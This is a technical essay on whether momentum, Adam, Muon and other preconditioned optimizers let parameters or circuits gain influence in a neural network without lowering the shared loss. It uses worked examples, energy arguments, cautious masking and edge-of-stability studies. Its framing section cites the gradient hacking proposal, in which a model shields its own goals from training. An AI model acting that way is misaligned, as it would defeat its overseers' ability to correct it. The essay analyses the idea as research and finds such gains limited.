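# Whether momentum and adaptive optimizers depart from following one shared loss gradient

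## What does it mean for all parameters to follow one gradient?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameter values and changes them a little at each of many thousands of steps to reduce a single number, the loss. The loss, written $L$, measures how badly the network does on average over its training data. For a language model, it is high when the network gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The optimizer is the rule that uses information about the loss to change the parameters.

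Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, needs only the gradient $g$, a list with one entry $g_i$ for each parameter, giving the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. Each parameter moves against its own slope, and since every slope belongs to the same loss, the parameters together move in a direction that lowers it. Hardly anyone trains a large network this way. Momentum, Adam, Muon and related optimizers use earlier gradients, or rescale and rotate the step, and can move individual parameters in the direction that raises the loss. These changes may only lower the same loss faster, or they may also let some part of the network (a parameter, a neuron, or a circuit spread over many parameters) gain influence without helping to lower the loss.

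### The update rules

Write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of a step. Gradient descent is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g .$$

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the whole training set at every step, so practitioners estimate it from a minibatch, a new random sample of the data at each step. The minibatch gradient matches the exact gradient on average but is noisy. Minibatches can still be large. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained language models on batches of up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, per step.

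Heavy-ball momentum puts a fading sum of all past gradients in place of the current one:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. A gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\beta^k$ in the current step. Lan, Liu and colleagues noted in *LCA* (2019) that at $\beta = 0.9$ the gradient information in a step is on average nine steps old. If a parameter's slope $g$ stays constant for long enough, the sum builds up to ten times $g$, and the parameter moves ten times as fast as under gradient descent at the same learning rate.

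Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta_1 m_i + (1-\beta_1)\, g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta_2 v_i + (1-\beta_2)\, g_i^2, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}.$$

The first average is momentum again, up to a constant factor. The second is the second-moment estimate, which tracks how large a parameter's gradients have been regardless of their sign, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Both averages start at zero, so the full algorithm also divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ at step $t$ to correct for this.) An average with coefficient $\beta$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, according to a rule of thumb in *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026). With the usual settings for language models, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2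 = 0.95$, the averages cover about ten and twenty steps.

Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 100 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.001. Gradient descent moves the first parameter 100,000 times as far as the second. Under Adam, $m_i$ settles at the gradient and $\sqrt{v_i}$ at its absolute value, so both parameters move by almost exactly $\eta$ per step.

AdamW, a variant of Adam, adds weight decay by also multiplying each parameter by a number slightly below one at every step. This pull towards zero does not come from the gradient of the loss.

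A general template covers most of these rules:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P g ,$$

where the preconditioner $P$ is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step. With the identity matrix for $P$, this is gradient descent. Adam without its momentum has a diagonal $P$, with the positive factor $1/(\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon)$ for parameter $i$. Optimizers that also use momentum put $m$ where the template has $g$.

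A diagonal $P$ handles each parameter separately, but most parameters of a language model belong to matrices whose entries work together. The Shampoo optimizer uses this structure. For each gradient matrix $G$, it keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ and multiplies the gradient on the left and right by their inverse fourth roots. Muon stores no such averages. Its momentum matrix $M$ can always be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of $M$ along each of its principal directions. Muon steps along $-UV^\top$, which gives all those directions about equal strength. Khona and colleagues point out that if Shampoo stops averaging over time, its step becomes exactly $UV^\top$, the same form that Muon uses.

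### What large language models use

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical paper on Adam's convergence, also surveys the optimizers used to train the 28 large language models that scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, as of June 2026. Every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepSeek's V3 were both trained with optimizers from the Adam family. Even the Muon runs used AdamW for the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Several leading developers don't disclose their optimizers, so the survey only suggests what they use.

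Later technical reports fit the pattern, with Muon taking a growing share. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains most modules with Muon and uses AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the prediction head and the normalisation weights. *Motif 3* (2026) also uses Muon as its primary optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces the usual convolution at the entrance to the image encoder with a plain matrix multiplication to make the layer compatible with Muon. Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP, a cross between Shampoo and Adam, consistently beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters, though they still call Adam-style optimizers the most common. Xu found no replacement that beats AdamW regardless of scale, batch size and tuning budget.

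In a current model, one loss supplies the gradient, and the designers choose different rates and formulas for turning that gradient into parameter updates in different parts of the network.

### The accounting identity

For a small step $\Delta\theta$, the change in the loss is approximately a sum over parameters of slope times movement:

$$L(\theta+\Delta\theta) - L(\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_i g_i\, \Delta\theta_i .$$

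Lan and colleagues used this elementary calculus to build a measuring method, Loss Change Allocation, which gives each parameter its own term in the change in loss. A term is negative when the parameter's movement helped lower the loss and positive when it helped raise it. A parameter contributes nothing if it stays put, however steep its slope, or if it moves where the loss is flat.

Under gradient descent $\Delta\theta_i = -\eta g_i$, so each term equals

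$$-\eta\, g_i^2 ,$$

and that can never be positive. Take two parameters with slopes 3 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.01. They move by −0.03 and +0.01. The first contributes −0.09 to the change in loss and the second −0.01, for a total of −0.10.

The same result holds for directions that combine many parameters, which may be a better unit than single parameters because anything interesting in a network involves many of them at once. For any direction $b$ of length one in parameter space, such as the combined change that would strengthen some circuit, gradient descent moves the network along $b$ by $-\eta\langle b, g\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The slope along $b$ is $\langle b, g\rangle$, so the contribution is $-\eta\langle b, g\rangle^2$, which again cannot be positive. The contributions from a full set of mutually perpendicular directions also add up to the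 total. In the example, the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ contribute −0.02 and −0.08, which add up to −0.10 as before.

Some evidence suggests that such directions can correspond to skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied a model learning to add three-digit numbers and split its loss along directions of high curvature. When they grouped training examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions. Grouping by the loss change along single directions also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. They concede that a skill may correspond to different directions at different points in training. The same may be true of a circuit, but the inequality holds for whichever direction corresponds to the circuit at a given step.

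This result applies to the average loss, so the loss on a particular example can still rise along a direction that lowers the average. It also assumes the exact gradient. With a minibatch estimate $\hat g$, the term for parameter $i$ becomes $-\eta\, g_i \hat g_i$, which is positive whenever noise flips the sign of $\hat g_i$. The term still averages out to $-\eta g_i^2$ over many minibatches drawn at the same parameter values.

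The words "to first order" also matter because the slope changes during the step. When Lan and colleagues added up first-order terms over the training of a small image classifier with minibatch gradients and momentum, the sum overstated the fall in loss by about 1,190 percent. They got the error for that network below a tenth of a percent by also measuring the gradient partway through each step. Each parameter's contribution to the change in loss can therefore be measured in real training runs if the gradient is measured at enough points, but the guarantee that no contribution is positive holds only for small steps along the exact gradient.

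### Selfish elements and the test for independent gain

The question of whether part of a network could escape the shared gradient comes from genetics. In a sexually reproducing organism, each of the two copies of a gene normally has a 50 percent chance of reaching a given offspring, so a gene spreads by helping the organism or by luck. Selfish genetic elements break that rule. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines them as stretches of DNA that can raise their own transmission at other genes' expense, even when the organism gets no benefit or is harmed. One example is the t-haplotype, a variant form of chromosome 17 in house mice. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 percent of his offspring, although two copies kill or sterilise the animal, depending on the variant.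 A network's parts are also shaped by a single process, training, and some writers on AI safety have asked whether one part could gain at the expense of the whole.

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), the best-known proposal of this kind, Evan Hubinger imagined a model that arranges its computation so that its performance collapses if training alters its own goals. The gradient then points away from altering those goals, and the optimizer follows the gradient. Momentum and preconditioning raise a separate possibility, that a component benefits from the gap between the gradient and the step the optimizer actually takes. Plain gradient descent has no such gap, which is the core of the argument that it rules out selfish parts.

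Any claim of that sort needs a standard, or every oddity of an optimizer will look like selfishness. A component makes an independent gain if all of the following hold:

1. Its influence on what the network computes grows, or survives where training would otherwise have worn it away.
2. No reduction of the shared loss, past or present, accounts for this.
3. The gain depends on a lasting property of the component itself.

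Influence here means how much the component changes the network's outputs, which one can test by removing it. The size of its weights is a poor measure of this. Lan and colleagues illustrate the point with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next does not change the loss.

The clause about past reductions is there because momentum can move a parameter in a direction that now increases the loss but reduced it ten steps ago. The definition does not require harm to the network. In *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) describe selfish genetic elements as often harming their host, and the usual definition also includes neutral elements.

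The requirement for a lasting property is also modeled on biology. The definition in *When Homing Endonuclease Meets Transposon* (2026) refers to characteristics of the genetic element that enhance its transmission. The t-haplotype, for example, disrupts the swimming of sperm in general but carries a variant gene that partly protects the sperm that inherit it. A gene that becomes common by chance, which geneticists call drift, has no such characteristic.

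Some training rules for large models ignore the gradient by design, which makes them a useful test of the standard. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adjusts a routing bias for each expert after every step according to how much traffic the expert has received. An idle expert can therefore gain traffic without having helped reduce the loss. But this advantage depends on being idle and fades as the load evens out, so it does not come from a lasting property of the expert. *Motif 3* uses a comparable rule that checks the attention heads every ten steps and scales down the weights of any head whose largest attention score has passed a threshold.

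Four weaker departures from gradient descent are easy to mistake for independent gain.

Rescaling changes how far each parameter moves for a given slope. Adam divides each parameter's update by $\sqrt{v_i}$, which lets parameters with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones, and a component may grow because of this. If every scaling factor is positive and there is no momentum, though, each parameter's update still either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, to first order. The component therefore still grows by lowering the loss, but it grows faster for the same gradient.

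Momentum delays the response to the current gradient because each step also depends on earlier gradients. A parameter's movement can therefore increase the loss for a while, but it moves in that direction because doing so reduced the shared loss earlier in training.

Loss-neutral drift is movement along directions in which the loss does not change, so a reduction in loss cannot explain it. In the ReLU example, the network's outputs also stay the same, so no component gains influence. Drift along other neutral directions may change the network's behavior on inputs outside its training data and could enlarge a component's role. That would count as independent gain only if a lasting property of the component caused the drift to favor it.

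A shifted target means that the optimizer settles somewhere other than the minimum of the average loss. Weight decay shifts the target explicitly. Adam can shift it through minibatch noise alone, as Dereich and colleagues proved for a class of simple problems. The whole network shares this shift, and a component that does well under it may simply suit the new resting point. A shifted target is still the hardest of the four to dismiss, because Adam's shift depends on the pattern of noise in each parameter's gradients, and a component active only on rare inputs could have an unusual pattern for as long as it exists.

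## Why does training sometimes move parameters uphill on the loss?

Momentum can move a parameter uphill because the current gradient is only one term in the sum that sets each step. Write $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$ and start with $m = 0$. The heavy-ball sum is then

$$m_k = g_k + \beta g_{k-1} + \beta^2 g_{k-2} + \dots + \beta^{k-1} g_1 .$$

When the older terms have the opposite sign to $g_k$ and outweigh it, the parameter moves in the direction that now raises the loss, and its term in the accounting identity, $-\eta\, g_k m_k$, is positive.

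### Overshooting the minimum

Take a single parameter with the loss $L = \tfrac12\theta^2$. The slope at $\theta$ is $\theta$ itself, and the minimum is at zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and a start from rest at $\theta = 1$, the first ten steps are:

| Step | Gradient $g$ | Sum $m$ | $\theta$ after the step | Loss $L$ | $L + \tfrac12\eta m^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 1.000 | 0.5000 | 0.500 |
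| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.4050 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.800 | 0.720 | 0.2592 | 0.421 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 2.340 | 0.486 | 0.1181 | 0.392 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 2.592 | 0.227 | 0.0257 | 0.362 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 2.560 | −0.029 | 0.0004 | 0.328 |
| 6 | −0.029 | 2.274 | −0.257 | 0.0329 | 0.292 |
| 7 | −0.257 | 1.790 | −0.436 | 0.0949 | 0.255 |
| 8 | −0.436 | 1.176 | −0.553 | 0.1530 | 0.222 |
| 9 | −0.553 | 0.505 | −0.604 | 0.1822 | 0.195 |
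| 10 | −0.604 | −0.149 | −0.589 | 0.1733 | 0.174 |

The parameter $\theta$ passes the minimum on step 5. The gradient at step 6 is −0.029, so plain gradient descent would move $\theta$ 0.003 towards zero. But the five earlier gradients still contribute 2.304 to the sum, so $\theta$ moves 0.227 away from zero instead. The loss rises from 0.0004 to 0.033 and keeps rising until step 9, when it reaches 0.182. By then, enough negative gradients have accumulated to reverse the parameter's direction.

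Gradient descent at the same learning rate never overshoots here, but it is slow. After five steps its loss is still 0.174.

### How long old gradients keep pushing

At $\beta = 0.9$, $m$ depends mostly on recent gradients. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2025) calculate in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* that the last six gradients carry about half the total weight. Suppose a slope stays constant until $m$ has built up to ten times the slope's value, and then the slope drops to zero. The parameter keeps moving, but only as far as nine steps at its previous speed would take it.

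Memory can also be much longer. AdEMAMix keeps Adam's usual average of gradients, $m_1$, and adds a slow one, $m_2$, typically with $\beta = 0.9999$. The slow average spreads half its weight over the last 6,930 gradients. Each parameter then moves by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_1 + \alpha\, m_2}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

with $\alpha$ usually between 4 and 10. By the same coasting arithmetic, the slow average alone could carry a parameter for the equivalent of 9,999 full-speed steps after its slope vanished. In practice the slope would usually reverse long before that, and the fast average would respond within a few steps.

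The optimizer includes the fast average because long memory alone works badly. Pagliardini and colleagues found that raising AdamW's own $\beta_1$ above 0.9 made results worse. On a two-dimensional test function with a curved valley, it made the parameters move fast but oscillate widely. A language model of 1.3 billion parameters trained with both averages on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. Gradients thousands of steps old must therefore still point mostly towards lower loss, or giving them so much weight would have hurt performance.

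### An energy that keeps falling

The last column of the table falls at every step, even while the loss rises. It is an energy function: the loss plus a term for stored momentum. The reason it falls is easiest to see in continuous time, where the steps become infinitely small. With time and momentum suitably rescaled, heavy ball becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = g - \gamma m .$$

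Here $\gamma$ is a positive friction constant that comes from $1-\beta$. The energy is $E = L(\theta) + \tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$, and its two parts change at the rates

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\langle g, m\rangle, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2 = \langle g, m\rangle - \gamma\lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\langle g, m\rangle$ cancels in the sum, which leaves

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\gamma\lVert m\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

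When the loss rises, the momentum term falls by at least as much. On step 6 of the example, the loss rises by 0.033 and the momentum term falls by 0.069, with friction accounting for the difference. The momentum term starts at zero and grows only while the loss is falling, so every uphill move uses up some of what the term gained during earlier descent, and the loss can't rise above its starting value.

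The same cancellation works for each parameter separately. Parameter $i$ changes the loss at the rate $-g_i m_i$ and its own store $\tfrac12 m_i^2$ at the rate $g_i m_i - \gamma m_i^2$. If it starts from rest, its total contribution to the change in loss up to any moment is therefore zero or negative. This also holds for any fixed direction $b$ that combines many parameters. Unlike plain gradient descent, heavy ball lets a component raise the loss for a while, but the component must first have lowered the loss by at least as much, which limits what a component could gain by exploiting stored momentum. (An alternative to tracking energy is to rewrite momentum as plain descent on a modified loss.)

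Other optimizers have energies of their own, several of which Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cautious Optimizers*, work out. Signed momentum moves every parameter at the same speed and uses only the sign of $m_i$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\operatorname{sign}(m), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = g - m .$$

Its energy is $L + \sum_i |m_i|$, which falls at the rate $\sum_i |m_i|$.

### Adam's energy and its limits

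Adam is harder because the denominator $\sqrt{v_i}$ changes during training. Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, study a model of a network with infinitely many neurons, described by the distribution of their parameters. Their energy, written here for a finite list of parameters, is

$$E = L + \frac{1}{2\rho_1}\sum_i \frac{m_i^2}{\sqrt{v_i+\varepsilon}} .$$

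The rates $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how fast Adam's two averages forget, with $\beta_1 = 1-\rho_1 h$ and $\beta_2 = 1-\rho_2 h$ for a small time step $h$. The energy never rises if $\rho_2 \le 4\rho_1$, a condition already known for finite networks. Huffman and Cohen extend the convergence result to

$$\rho_2 \le 4\rho_1\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{K^2}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest size any coordinate of the gradient can reach. In the extended range the energy may rise early on if the second-moment estimate starts above $K^2$, but the total rise is finite.

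The theorem assumes exact gradients that change continuously with the parameters, infinitely small steps, a loss bounded from below, and parameters that do not drift to infinity. It also needs a mild condition on the starting values, which holds when both averages start at zero, as they usually do. Under these assumptions, the momentum and the gradient both go to zero, on average over the neurons, and the loss converges to a finite value, which may not be a minimum.

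Common settings lie well inside the range. For example, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ give $\rho_2/\rho_1 = 1/2$. As with heavy ball, the cancellation happens separately for each parameter, so under these settings a parameter that starts from rest cannot raise the loss by more than it has already lowered it.

Outside the extended range, this guarantee fails. When $v_i$ drops quickly, the denominator shrinks and the same momentum moves the parameter further, which can add energy that didn't come from descending the loss. Huffman and Cohen use this to construct a smooth loss in three dimensions on which Adam circles forever. In each cycle one coordinate gains energy and the other two lose it, which implies that the first repeatedly raises the loss while the others bring it back down. This is the clearest case so far of a parameter moving uphill at the expense of others, but it requires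 a second-moment estimate that decays at least four times as fast as the momentum. The coordinate also returns to where it started, with no lasting gain.

Noise is a more practical limit. Adding random noise to the momentum keeps injecting energy, and the system then never comes to rest.

### Blocking the uphill moves

If uphill moves are only a side effect of memory, an optimizer should work without them. Liang and colleagues tested this with a one-line change to existing optimizers. Let $u$ be the proposed update, which would move the parameters by $-\eta u$, and let $g$ be the current gradient. Their cautious version sets to zero every coordinate of $u$ where $u_i g_i \le 0$ and scales up the rest to compensate.

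In continuous time with exact gradients, the masked system provably lowers the loss at every moment. From any given state, both the loss and the original energy fall at least as fast as they would without the mask. The guarantee is weaker for discrete steps. If the loss is smooth and the step is short enough, a single masked step reaches a loss at least as low as an ordinary step from the same point. This guarantee doesn't extend to many steps because the two optimizers soon reach different points.

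Masking can't trap a parameter on a slope, because the momentum keeps accumulating gradients while the mask holds the parameter still. In the worked example, without the rescaling, the mask would stop $\theta$ at −0.029 on step 6 and hold it there until step 27. By then the new gradients would have cancelled the old momentum, and $\theta$ would start moving back towards zero.

When Liang and colleagues trained a language model of 100 million parameters with cautious AdamW, the share of coordinates that the mask blocked at each step settled at about 45 percent. Overshoot can't explain all of this, because the mask would block about 36 percent at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ even if the gradients were pure Gaussian noise, independent from step to step. The higher observed share suggests that successive gradients tend to reverse, as they would if parameters were bouncing back and forth, although coordinates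 with a gradient of exactly zero also count as blocked.

On that model, the cautious version of AdamW lowered the best perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) only slightly, from 18.97 to 18.68. The gain was larger for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of its momentum. Its best perplexity fell from 21.40 to 19.80, and the cautious version trained stably at a learning rate where ordinary Lion diverged. When the settings for both versions of AdamW were tuned thoroughly, the gain shrank to between 0.1 and 1 percent on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The cautious version also worked best with a longer memory, with $\beta_1$ of 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.9 for ordinary AdamW. Longer memory causes more overshoot, which the mask removes.

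Xu describes the mask as a trust filter on momentum and argues that a fair comparison must record both the share of active coordinates and the size of the update after masking. With 55 percent of coordinates active, rescaling multiplies the surviving updates by about 1.8, so larger steps could explain part of any gain. Still, AdamW reaches almost the same loss when the mask blocks every coordinate update that would go uphill on the current minibatch loss. Uphill moves therefore seem to contribute little to the final loss, though perplexity can't show whether the networks trained with and without the mask contain the same circuits.

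### Magma

Magma, a more recent method, also compares momentum with the current gradient but lets uphill moves through. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, divide the parameters into blocks and toss a coin for each block at every step. A block that loses the toss stays where it is, though its momentum still takes in the new gradient. A block that wins moves by the base optimizer's update times an alignment score. The score comes from

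$$\tilde s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\cos(m, g)}{2}\right),$$

smoothed over recent steps. The cosine is 1 when a block's momentum and gradient point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, and the sigmoid function turns this into a score between about 0.38 and 0.62. A block whose momentum directly opposes its gradient therefore still moves, at about 60 percent of the rate of a perfectly aligned block.

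The gains were much larger than those from cautious masking. On Llama-style models with about a billion parameters, RMSProp (essentially Adam without momentum) combined with Magma reached a perplexity of 13.19, against 16.35 for Adam, 15.92 for cautious Adam and 14.52 for Muon. The Muon figure comes from an earlier paper that Joo and colleagues cite, so that comparison is less direct.

Most of Magma's benefit may come from skipping blocks at random. At 130 million parameters, plain RMSProp scored 22.64. Random skipping without any alignment score lowered this to 21.81, and full Magma reached 21.66. Joo and colleagues show that random skipping adds a penalty for moving along sharply curved directions, which they use to explain its effect. They found no improvement over AdamW on an image classifier, which they attribute to the different curvature of such networks. Magma's success is therefore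 weak evidence that uphill moves are harmful and stronger evidence that curvature matters.

### Uphill steps without momentum

Curvature can send even plain gradient descent uphill. On the loss $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, one step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta a$ and changes the loss by exactly

$$-\eta g^2\left(1-\frac{\eta a}{2}\right).$$

The correction for curvature outweighs the first-order term $-\eta g^2$ once the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Each step then crosses the valley and lands higher on the other side. With $\eta = 0.01$, the threshold is 200. If $a$ is 210, $\theta$ changes sign and grows 10 percent in magnitude at every step, so the loss grows by 21 percent.

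Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that a sensible learning rate usually doesn't prevent these uphill steps. They trained small image classifiers by gradient descent on the whole training set, without momentum or minibatch noise, and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered there.

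In one run with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness reached 200 and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked. Training then recovered, and the loss kept falling over long stretches while rising and falling over short ones. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again, which suggests that the higher learning rate had been limiting it. Learning rates small enough to avoid the edge made training much slower.

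Momentum and preconditioning move the threshold:

| Optimizer, exact gradients | Threshold | At $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2/\eta$ | – |
| Heavy ball | $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ | $3.8/\eta$ |
| Adam | $(2+2\beta_1)/\big((1-\beta_1)\eta\big)$ | $38/\eta$ |

For Adam, the relevant quantity is the sharpness after the preconditioner rescales the parameters. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) derived the threshold from a simplified Adam that freezes the second-moment estimate at its current value. They found that under real Adam this sharpness settles at the same threshold, except at some extremely small learning rates. It also settled at the corresponding threshold under RMSProp, which has no momentum, so stored momentum can't be the only reason adaptive optimizers move uphill.

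The two edges have different effects on where training goes. Gradient descent can't stay in a region where the sharpness exceeds its threshold, but Adam can often enter such a region because its second-moment estimate grows with the larger gradients there and shortens the steps.

Minibatch noise makes the loss go up and down even when training is stable, so a rise in loss alone doesn't show instability. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore restarted small image-classification runs from saved checkpoints with a slight change, such as a higher learning rate. Changes that should destabilise training made the loss spike before the run settled again, as expected near a stability limit.

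Andreyev and colleagues measured the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient. With large batches, this curvature settled near the heavy-ball threshold, $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. With small batches, it settled at $2(1-\beta)/\eta$, which is 19 times lower at $\beta = 0.9$. Momentum raises the curvature at which gradient descent stays stable when the gradient is accurate, but lowers it when the gradient is noisy. They place much ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, between these two regimes.

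The swings at the edge largely cancel from one step to the next, but they have a lasting effect. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives a smooth path that accurately predicts the time-averaged course of training at the edge, both for gradient descent and for a simplified RMSProp with one denominator for all parameters. For that RMSProp, a path calculated without the swings leads somewhere else. The uphill half of each swing therefore helps determine where training ends up. Its effect depends on curvature, which can differ from one component to another. Gradient descent could therefore favor a flatter circuit over one that works only where the loss is sharply curved, even if both lower the loss equally well.

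## What do Adam's scaling and other preconditioners do to the direction of a step?

If the optimizer has no momentum, the gradient is exact and the steps are tiny, then each step is $-\eta P g$, and any departure from gradient descent comes from the preconditioner $P$.

### One positive factor per parameter

When $P$ is diagonal with positive entries $p_i$, as in Adam without momentum, the update to parameter $i$ changes the loss, to first order, by $-\eta\, p_i\, g_i^2$. This is never positive, so to first order no parameter's update increases the loss.

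If the factors also stay fixed during training, the optimizer is plain gradient descent on the rescaled parameters $\varphi_i = \theta_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $\varphi_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i}\,g_i$, so gradient descent on $\varphi$ changes $\varphi_i$ by $-\eta\sqrt{p_i}\,g_i$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{p_i}$ converts this into a change in $\theta_i$ of $-\eta p_i g_i$, which equals the preconditioned step exactly, however large the step is.

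Neither set of units is more correct than the other. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about theories in which synapses follow a gradient. It compares the modeller to a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, a line drawn the same way gives a different route up the same mountain.

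Game theory has a similar result. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) studies players that each adjust their own parameters to reduce their own loss. If each player's gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient of one shared function, the players have no real conflict, and the game is a potential game. Under a fixed diagonal preconditioner, parameter $i$ moves like a player whose loss is $p_i L$. This is the strongest argument that preconditioning only rescales each parameter's gradient.

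Adam's factors change during training, so its units change too. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that with infinitely small steps, a factor shared by all parameters can vary over time without changing the path of gradient descent, so it affects only the speed of training. Adam gives each parameter its own factor, which can change the path.

### Circuits can still move uphill

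Scaling the earlier gradient $g = (3, -1)$ by $(0.1, 1)$ gives the step $\eta\,(-0.3, +1)$. Both parameters move downhill, and the loss falls at the rate $0.1\times 9 + 1\times 1 = 1.9$ per unit of $\eta$.

Suppose that moving along $(1,1)$ strengthens some circuit. The slope in that direction is $3-1 = 2$, so strengthening the circuit raises the loss. Gradient descent weakens the circuit by lowering $\theta_1+\theta_2$ by $2\eta$, but the scaled step strengthens it by raising $\theta_1+\theta_2$ by $0.7\eta$. In the accounting identity, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ contributes $+0.7$ and the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-2.6$, for the same total of $-1.9$.

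The change to one parameter weakens the circuit, while the change to the other strengthens it. In the gradient, the weakening effect is three times as strong as the strengthening effect, but after scaling it is only 0.3 times as strong.

For any direction $b$ of length one, the contribution is

$$-\eta\,\langle b, g\rangle\,\langle b, Pg\rangle .$$

This is guaranteed to be zero or negative for every gradient only if $P$ stretches $b$ without turning it. If $P$ is diagonal, it must therefore scale every parameter that $b$ involves by the same factor. A single parameter always meets this condition, but under Adam a circuit spread over many parameters almost never does. A step can therefore be a descent step for every parameter without being one for every circuit.

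The size of the effect depends on how unequal the factors are. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest, a direction can raise the loss by at most

$$\frac{(\sqrt\kappa-1)^2}{4\sqrt\kappa}$$

times the total fall. (This follows from Kantorovich's inequality, a standard bound in linear algebra.) For $\kappa = 10$ the limit is 0.370, and the example reaches $0.7/1.9 = 0.368$. For $\kappa = 10{,}000$ it is about 25, so one direction could raise the loss by up to 25 times the net fall while other directions more than made up for it. These are worst cases over all gradients and directions.

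Without its averaging, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount against the sign of its slope. For example, a circuit might use eleven parameters equally, one with slope 20 and ten with slope −1. The slopes add up to 10, so gradient descent weakens the circuit. Sign descent lowers one parameter and raises ten by the same amount, which strengthens the circuit.

Some of this depends on how we split a step into a part along the circuit and a remainder. The figures above use directions that are perpendicular in the original units. If we instead use directions that are perpendicular in the rescaled units, where the same optimizer is plain gradient descent, the remainder lies along $(1,-10)$ in the original units. The step is then $-0.18$ times $(1,1)$ plus $-0.12$ times $(1,-10)$, and both parts lower the loss. But the change in $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is the same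 for either split. If that sum measures the circuit's strength, gradient descent weakens the circuit and the scaled optimizer strengthens it.

The growth need not last. Suppose the loss is a round bowl with curvature 1 in every direction, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. Under the scaled optimizer, $\theta_1+\theta_2$ rises by 0.36 until time 1.3, returns to its starting value at about time 4 and ends 2 below it, where gradient descent would also leave it. The second parameter covers most of its distance to the minimum early, and the slower first parameter then reverses the rise. A preconditioner that scales every direction by a positive amount can't create new resting points, because $Pg$ is zero only where $g$ is zero. But a network has many minima, and an early difference in path could lead it to a different one.

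Geneticists call a similar case hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene variant spreads because it sits next to a beneficial one on the chromosome. In the example, the circuit grows because it shares a parameter with a change that lowers the loss. The shared loss therefore explains the growth, even though the circuit itself does not help.

### Preconditioners that mix parameters

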